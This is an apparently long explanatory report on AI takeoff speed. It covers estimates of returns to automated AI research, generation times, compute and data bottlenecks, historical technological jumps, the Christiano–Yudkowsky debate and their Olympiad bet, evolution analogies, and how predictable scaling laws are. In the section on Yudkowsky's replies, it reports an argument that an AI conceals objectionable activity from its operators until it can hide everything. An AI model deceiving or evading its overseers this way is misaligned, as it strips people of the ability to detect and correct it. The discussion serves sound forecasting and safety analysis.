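Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from years in which people did the work. When software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. The values in the worked example are averages of estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models.

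The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values below 1. The evidence therefore slightly favours acceleration after full automation, if nothing else slows progress.

Ho and Whitfill's second method used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency tripled. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of the cost of research, these figures give an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold.

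The true value could be lower than the estimates based on papers for several reasons. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from extra chips. Some software improvements also need large amounts of computing power to be worth much. For example, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. The λ of 1.40 is also a warning sign, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes the work go 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord, following the usual convention, takes λ to be at most 1.

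Other considerations suggest that the estimates are too low. Most leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolding. They also count researchers without allowing for the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could. OpenAI draws on academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than in the companies, so including that research would raise the estimate.

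Paper counts can understate or overstate the research effort behind language models. These models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the relevant work. But counting every vision paper would include a great deal of work that never helped language models.

The most serious difficulty would remain even with better data. Jones's equation describes economies whose research workforce grows by a few percent a year, and Ho and Whitfill warn that it may be badly wrong when the workforce grows by orders of magnitude. The equation puts no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. With λ at 1.40, it implies that a thousandfold increase in researchers would cut the doubling time from 4.5 months to about twelve minutes. Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting their example from today's pace. Ho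 and Whitfill object that no number of geniuses could produce unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time to run and some discoveries have to come before others.

### The time each round takes

In the growth equation, every small improvement immediately starts contributing to the next one. In practice, people or AI systems must first design, train and deploy the improved system. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and argues that earlier models went wrong by leaving it out.

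When r is above 1, the growth equation makes A infinite at a definite date. In the worked example, the doubling times of 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and so on add up to less than 19 months, however many terms you include. A graph of A would climb towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects infinite capability. They expect the equation to stop applying before then, but think it might describe a large part of the climb.

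He shows that growth in separate rounds can reach a vertical asymptote only if A grows without limit over the rounds and the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. If every round takes at least a week, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date.

Growth with a fixed generation time can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round adds A² to A. Starting from 2, A goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and after three more rounds it has 27 digits. A eventually exceeds any exponential curve but has no vertical asymptote. Ord thinks that this kind of growth, which seemed like a curiosity in the earlier models, is the normal case once a model accounts for the length of each round.

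The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of the other kind in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems then take over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling these digital researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year, and the one after that six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year because the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord shows that this would happen even if each round added the same fixed amount to A, as long as the rounds kept shrinking like this. They must shrink fast enough that their total length stays finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also approach zero, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no vertical asymptote.

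If λ, β and the starting pace in the worked example stay the same, but improvements join the research workforce only at the end of each three-month round, the tenfold speed-up takes about 27 months instead of 17, by a rough calculation that isn't Ord's. The jumps between generations also grow. The software improves by a factor of about 1.4 in the first round and 3.5 in the ninth. Longer rounds give evaluators more time with each system, but make their findings less useful for predicting the next one.

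Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. Redesigning a model's scaffolding may take seconds, but scaffolding is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. He thinks a plausible path would begin with the present exponential growth. Growth would then accelerate as machines replaced people and generation times fell, settle into a much faster exponential once generation times could fall no further, and eventually level off.

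A minimum generation time rules out a vertical asymptote, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, if that means years of progress within months. Ord says that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, would bring many of the dangers.

### What a few years of measurements can show

Suppose researchers measure AI progress for two years and find that the growth rate rises as A rises. In Jones's equation λ and β are constants, so a finding like this would settle the matter. Without that assumption it doesn't. Let f(A) be the speed of improvement at each level of A, whatever form it takes. If improvement is continuous, the time needed to reach infinity is

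t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from today's level of A upwards without limit.

Growth has a vertical asymptote only if the total time needed to pass through all higher levels of capability is finite. Almost all of those levels lie above any that anyone has measured, and growth could speed up or slow down there. Current growth rates therefore can't settle whether the total is finite. The same problem arises when progress comes in discrete generations, because the total then depends on how generation times shrink over the whole future.

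Ord gives the example of a capability measure, A, that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It is therefore finite at every date, even though its early growth looks like the start of a rise to infinity. For this reason, Ord treats accelerating growth as limited evidence for an explosion and slowing growth as limited evidence against one. He would also want to know how the returns are changing and how far the generation time can fall.

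Small errors in r matter most near the threshold, where an r of 1.05 leads to acceleration and an r of 0.95 leads to fading. Ho and Whitfill's intervals are far too wide to distinguish the two. The difference hardly matters over a short period, though. With the same β and starting pace as before, software would double about 2.8 times in the first year if r were 1.05 and about 2.6 times if it were 0.95. If the model is roughly right, developers could make a reasonable forecast for next year without knowing whether progress will eventually explode. The forecast would still fail if a bottleneck appeared or a new method changed the returns.

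Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo, the usual rating system for chess players. Because Elo is logarithmic, this means the odds that a new program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Some measures can reach infinity after only a small improvement. A system that stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks has an infinite average time between failures, even if its accuracy has only risen from just over 99 percent to 100 percent. Ord counts METR's time horizon among these measures, since it is in some ways like an average time between failures.

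### What could hold progress back

The equation covers only labour and ideas, but research also needs chips for experiments. If labour can substitute for experiments, a huge AI workforce could keep making progress with a fixed number of chips, for example by designing better small experiments. If it can't, the researchers will be left waiting for results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use σ (sigma) to measure how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r above 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of computing power limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require new ideas to get easier to find as software improved. But if they did, a constant number of human researchers could also have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider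 implausible.

One estimate of σ uses spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher, as would be expected if it could easily replace labour. The resulting σ was 2.58, which favours an explosion.

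But the leading AI models also grew much larger, so an experiment at close to their scale took more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which of the two measures is used.

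The data can't show which version is right. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio needn't distort the estimate of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

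Compute would limit AI research less if small experiments could stand in for large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. That would be a one-off gain, though. To remove the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. But Chan and colleagues note that if experiments have to grow in step with the leading models, an algorithm that improves the efficiency of research and training equally doesn't increase the number of useful experiments.

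A compute bottleneck may still allow a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which σ is about 0.83, so labour and computing power are only moderately hard to substitute for each other. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by at most about thirtyfold. Ho and Whitfill consider the borderline case, where σ is exactly 1. The relevant value of r is then the original r multiplied by labour's share of research costs, which is about a third. All their estimates of r fall below 1 after this adjustment, so progress would speed up at first and later fade.

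Computing power also contributes to AI progress directly, through larger training runs. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from more computing power and half from better software. On that assumption, if the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its present pace. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing power available for training. Once AI researchers reached that level, capability would stop rising until more chips arrived.

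Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In fields where results are quick to check, developers can partly replace internet text with model-generated data. AI research is one such field, while biology is less suited because its physical tests are slower.

Tasks that only people can do might limit how much AI can speed up research. If they make up a tenth of the time a project takes, and the rest has to wait for them, then making the other nine-tenths instantaneous speeds up the project at most tenfold. The human share may shrink as systems improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two effects of better technology. One is more AI research from each unit of computing power, and the other is a smaller share of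 tasks that only people can do. A more capable system might take over some of those tasks, but more copies of an existing system can't. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion despite such tasks, but they know of no data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

A similar problem can arise within the software. Suppose two processes each account for half of the computation, and AI systems improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computation, the total would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because AI can't improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Abilities useful for improving algorithms could therefore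 advance much faster than broader ones, although a discovery in the narrow area might later apply more widely.

Training runs can take three months or more, which sets a minimum generation time for any improvement that needs a new model. Developers can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training. More efficient training would also let them reach a given level of capability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

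### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems already speed up progress enough to keep it accelerating by themselves, without any growth in human labour or computing power. Their rough calculation suggests that they don't. It multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic progress)

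The first quantity is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives 1. The third is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has gone with a gain of about 6.5 points, and an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency is assumed to have the same effect. The product of the three quantities exceeds 1 if the second is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

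Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold to reach the threshold.

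The fourfold figure comes from staff judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. They think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues accept that AI systems have not reached the threshold, but think newer ones are probably approaching it.

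The threshold itself is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a later estimate of tenfold a year, which counts all stages of development. Putting the tenfold figure into their formula and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, and the estimated 9% would then be enough. The lowest figure they list, 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining, raises the threshold to about 42%. They don't make these substitutions themselves. Research inputs may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold. Their verdict is a reasonable reading of weak data, but one better measurement could reverse it.

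Acceleration could also come from outside the software loop. More capable AI brings in revenue, which companies spend on chips and data that make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower, but it weakens the case for assuming that a fixed supply of chips would stop an acceleration. They say that tracking their three-part product is arguably the most important empirical task for judging whether self-sustaining acceleration will occur. One way to estimate the product's middle term requires knowing the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on this.

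## Past technologies and human evolution as precedents

The mathematical models depend on quantities that nobody has measured well. Another way to estimate the chance of a sudden gain is to count how often other technologies have had one. The research group AI Impacts attempts this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

### Jumps measured in years

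For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and worked out how many years ahead of schedule the record had arrived. Suppose the best machine makes 600 units a day, and that figure has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, someone builds a machine that makes 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

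AI Impacts examined 38 trends and counted jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It called jumps of a hundred years or more large, and it called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from any plausible continuation.

| | 10 years or more | 100 years or more | 100 years or more, and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one jump | 20 | 15 | 12 |
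| Jumps in all | 88 | 39 | 14 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps, because one event can affect several trends. Two of the 38 trends, chess program ratings and image-recognition error rates, concerned AI. Neither had a jump of ten years, but the image-recognition trend is weak evidence because it had only two years of earlier data.

Explosives had one of the biggest jumps. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of its own weight. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500. Getting there from 2 takes

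log₂(4,500 / 2) ≈ 11.1 doublings,

or about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which fitted the trend to individual explosives, puts the jump at around 7,000 years. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still gave more than 3,000.

The same bombs did not clearly deliver more explosive power per dollar than conventional explosives. In 2014 dollars, making one more bomb of the Nagasaki type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the figure to $111,000. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

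AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find plenty of small ones. The wider data fit this idea, since trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. If the pattern carries over to AI, the abilities customers pay for should improve fairly smoothly, while abilities that developers aren't trying to improve, such as recognising a test, could be more prone to jumps.

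Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Aeroplanes then gained speed and range, and the first to cross the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the ocean jumped because gradual gains in range had made the flight possible. Grace points out that the first intercontinental missiles brought a similar jump in 1957, which people could have foreseen by watching rocket speeds.

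The size of a jump also depends on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that the size of British warships had been following, which had a vertical asymptote in the late 1860s. The growth implied by that steeper curve did not happen, and by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a bigger ship.

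A jump may also be a sign of further gains. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who wait for a jump before working on safeguards may have less time than they expect before the next gain.

### From a list of jumps to a base rate

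The proportion of 12 trends in 38 (32%) isn't the chance that a typical technology will jump, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends likely to contain discontinuities and even offered a bounty for suggestions. It treats its figures as a loose upper bound on the frequency of discontinuities in similar trends. The bound is loose partly because AI Impacts studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

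Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) tries to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere thought that 19 of them had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust jumps, which leaves 4 in 50, and he rounded this to 10%. For a technology that jumps at all, he put the chance of the jump at about 1% a year.

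Sempere based these figures on his own judgement, mostly after reading the Wikipedia entries, and he suspects his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many. But he also thinks AI Impacts' test for robustness excludes real jumps that are poorly documented, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

A commenter on his essay makes the more basic objection that, with enough hindsight, someone can find a measure on which almost anything was continuous, but what matters is whether the people affected had time to react. For example, European shipbuilding may have advanced smoothly, but the Aztecs encountered the resulting ships suddenly.

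### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the modern case for gradual takeoff to a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At about 3% a year, output takes 23 years to double.

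His main reason is that a worse version of a technology usually comes first. Before there is incredibly powerful AI, there will be AI that is merely very powerful, which might be enough to raise growth to 50% a year. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years rather than months. When a goal is obviously valuable, many people work towards it and use up the easy improvements, so further progress comes in smaller steps. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and in an important field people notice and invest in it well before it takes the lead, which gives them time to collect data.

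Gradual takeoff in this sense is still extremely fast by historical standards. Christiano argues that it would bring AI's effects sooner, because weaker systems would transform the world before the most powerful ones appeared. Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Davidson expects significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

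There is little historical precedent for a takeoff faster than the one Christiano expects. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two candidates, both around the beginning of agriculture. Output estimates for that era are based largely on guesses about population, and Christiano expects revisions to smooth them out. He still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third.

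### Yudkowsky's replies

Discussing the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that powerful AI would have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was a pile of uranium and graphite that was almost self-sustaining but useless as a power source. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. A commenter on Sempere's essay attributes that jump to a large investment rather than a technological leap. If so, people could have looked for warning signs in the spending.

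Yudkowsky also argued that a smooth gain in ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity has good reason to avoid anything its operators would object to, because they would catch it. Once it is confident that it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason. The smile-seeking AI faced a similar threshold.

Yudkowsky objects to using world output because obstacles can delay or block an invention's effect on the economy. Someone may design a vaccine in a day, but testing, approval and manufacture take much longer, so designing it in an hour would hardly affect output. Regulation could keep capable self-driving cars off the roads. He therefore expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI could get around such obstacles, and everyone to die almost at once after that. On this view, smooth growth in output is little evidence of whether capability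 is growing smoothly.

He is right that economic output can lag behind capability, so output is a poor early-warning signal. But his view is hard to test in this form, because it predicts an ordinary economy right up to the catastrophe. Christiano's forecast is easier to prove wrong.

In the discussion that followed, Christiano said he was predicting that the performance of AI systems would grow fairly continuously and predictably, not that AI was safe or even that the danger would emerge gradually. So someone who rejects the Priority claim can't rely on his forecast alone, and also needs to show that people would use the extra time well. Yudkowsky doubted that they would, noting that rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic once they had most of the doses they needed themselves.

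### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer-term event on which they disagreed, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students. Christiano published the terms in February 2022. The question was whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal within its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%.

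They staked no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, meaning observers should double the odds they gave his view relative to Christiano's, because his 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. If none did, the odds should move towards Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1.

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. The contest's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Both systems solved the first five problems but failed the sixth, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule. Yudkowsky therefore won on the gold medal. Christiano had given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system did.

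Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. But the result is better evidence that he underestimated the pace of progress than that progress jumped. DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, a year before the win. That was one point short of gold, although they needed up to three days for some problems. Yudkowsky hadn't confidently predicted gold either, since he put the probability at "at least 16%".

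### Two lessons from human evolution

Human evolution is the precedent for the sharp left turn. Chimpanzees' brains are built much like ours, but chimpanzees have not built spacecraft or power stations. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small improvement in design can greatly increase power. If AI is similar, the next system could have far more options than the last without looking very different to its developers.

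*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's reply that natural selection did not select for technological power. Species change continuously in traits that affect reproduction, while other traits can change very quickly as side effects. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so he expects usefulness to improve more steadily. His reply follows the same logic as AI Impacts' finding about product features.

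Yudkowsky answers that the human case is more striking because selection was indirect. Our ancestors' brains adapted to chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, yet they turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He concludes that some designs are capable across a huge range of subjects, and that a small change can reach them. This seems a fair inference about what is possible, but it doesn't follow that developers who test for usefulness at every stage would reach such a design without first building many partly general systems.

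Natural selection also shaped human motives. It favours whatever leaves more descendants, and a taste for sugar and a desire for sex served that end well enough in ancestral conditions. People still have these desires, but now they buy sweets and use contraception. Writers who worry about alignment see this as a context change problem that has already happened, and fear that AI training will produce the same problem.

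Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is a poor model of how developers train networks. Selection shaped brains only indirectly, through genes that set up each new brain to learn from its own surroundings. A woman who likes ice cream grew up with it and found it rewarding. She didn't acquire her tastes on the savannah and then carry them into a city. Pope compares ancestral and modern people to two systems trained separately in different environments, whereas the usual worry is about one trained system that enters a new environment.

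Pope also thinks the human leap in ability had causes specific to evolution. Brains learn far faster than genes change, but for most of history nearly everything an individual learned died with it. Once people could pass on much more through culture, knowledge accumulated quickly. AI training has no such bottleneck, since the network's weights keep what it learns from one step to the next. Models also already learn from human culture during pretraining. This weakens Soares's comparison between an AI's later gains and the knowledge people store in textbooks.

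Pope's criticism makes the analogy much weaker evidence about neural networks, but a narrower worry remains. The genes that made sugar rewarding worked well for a very long time before sugary food became easy to get. A developer can create the same problem by choosing a reward that matches what people want only in familiar conditions. Researchers can look for this problem directly in trained networks, which should tell them more than the history of one species.

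### Does AI belong with these cases?

Past technologies can supply a starting probability. Sempere's figures give an ordinary technology roughly a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in its first ten years. For AI, he raised the lifetime chance from 10% to 30% and the yearly rate from 1% to 2%, which works out to about 5% over ten years. He says he didn't make the adjustment in a principled way. The right adjustment depends on how much AI resembles past technologies, which can't be determined by counting past cases.

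Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* gives a specific reason to expect nuclear weapons to be an exception to gradual progress. It explains that physics offers only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, so the case for gradual progress made no strong prediction about nuclear weapons. Someone who treats AI as a similar exception needs a comparable reason. One commenter on the essay suggests ease of copying, since the United States had the bomb in 1945 but couldn't mass-produce it until after 1950, whereas a company can copy finished software almost immediately.

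A critic of Christiano's wider argument imagines a universe in which a particle collider could destroy the world. Its economic history might look just like ours, and its inhabitants would have to study the physics to learn about the danger, because the collider's modest share of world output would be no evidence either way. The equivalent for AI is to study how the systems work and what drives their improvement. Sempere acknowledges that his probabilities might apply only while humans do the research.

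## Experiments on predicting abilities from smaller models

Researchers can test how predictable AI systems are more directly through experiments than by studying past systems. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and compare the curve's prediction with the results of a larger model. If such forecasts are reliable, developers can estimate what a system will be able to do before they build it. The method works well for the error that pretraining minimizes, but less well for the abilities people care about.

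### Training error

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on each token of a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and developers average this over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 90%, the loss would be 0.11.

A scaling law relates this loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power used in training. In a common notation, the most widely used version is

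L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Researchers fit the other five values to their results. The term e is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become, partly because text is not perfectly predictable.

OpenAI used a simpler law for GPT-4, with training compute C as the only input. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it as

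L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. If b were −0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the loss above c, and a 10,000-fold increase would remove about 37%. OpenAI used the law to forecast the final loss of GPT-4, a model now several generations old, on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted the law to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It reported that the forecast was highly accurate.

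In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested them on models with 268 million. If training data grows in proportion to model size, the largest model takes about 64 times as much compute as a 34-million-weight one. The accuracy of the forecast depended mostly on how thoroughly they had searched for good hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as how much each training step changes the weights. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

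Small models need thorough tuning because good settings are rarer for them. About 8% of the combinations tried at 4 million weights came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings may mistake the effect of bad settings for the effect of size. Even with thorough tuning, long extrapolations aren't reliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss.

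### Abilities that appear suddenly

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but a downstream task may depend on a small part of what the model has learned, so two models with nearly the same loss can get very different scores. On hard tasks, small models may also all score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to this problem in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which described abilities that appear only in larger models as emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialized programming among the abilities that people have called emergent. Typically, models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale, and well above chance beyond that. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), an early study using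 BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, proposed measures of "linearity" and "breakthroughness", roughly how steadily and how suddenly performance improves with scale.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps might be a mirage produced by how researchers score answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes their case, a score that requires an exact match can jump while the model's probabilities for individual tokens improve smoothly.

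Suppose a question takes ten steps, and a marker gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets credit with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

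If a question takes ten steps and earns credit only when every step is right, raising accuracy on each step from 50% to 70% hardly changes the final score, but raising it from 80% to 95% lifts the score from 11% to 60%. The number of questions also matters. On a 100-question test, a model with 50% accuracy on each step would score zero about nine times in ten. A researcher who had measured accuracy on the individual steps could still have predicted the improvement.

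One reply is that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, since a program with one wrong line may not run. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about measures such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which show progress in small models but are not what anyone wants to predict. Whether a system can complete the whole task often matters for the context change problem too. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, people may have been able to predict some of the jumps, but the change in a system's options would be no more gradual.

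Some jumps also remain when the measure changes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, accept that a different score can sometimes remove a jump, but cite later research in which other breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". The calculation above can't explain those jumps if performance on the individual steps improves abruptly. It also requires researchers to know the steps, which are easier to identify for long multiplication than for running a business.

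### How often the curves fit

Lourie and colleagues also looked at how common irregular results are. They went back to an earlier study of 46 downstream tasks, and checked whether accuracy on each followed a simple curve:

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

In this equation, y is the model's score and x measures its loss on validation text, which researchers keep out of the training data. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably.

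The other 61% were not all emergent, because breakthroughs were only one of five irregular patterns. On some tasks larger models did worse, and on others the scores went up and down, were very noisy or had no trend. The result concerns how well one family of curves fitted existing data. It doesn't directly test forecasts, and a more flexible curve might do better.

Some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three showed a different trend there. Scores on one set of common-sense questions went up and down in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may overcome these difficulties,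 as they once made neural networks easier to train.

### Forecasts tested on new results

Several papers from 2026 test improved methods on results not used to fit them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) predict how a training run will continue. The hinted scaling laws of van Adrichem and colleagues predict the scores of larger models from smaller ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) predicts the best scores that a later set of released models will reach.

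| Test | Held-out results | How far ahead in compute | Error | Error of a simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The last 80% of runs with new random seeds, new data or a new model family | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Patel and colleagues | The end of one training run | About 18 times | 2.4 points | 5.9 points from loss, 5.5 from compute |
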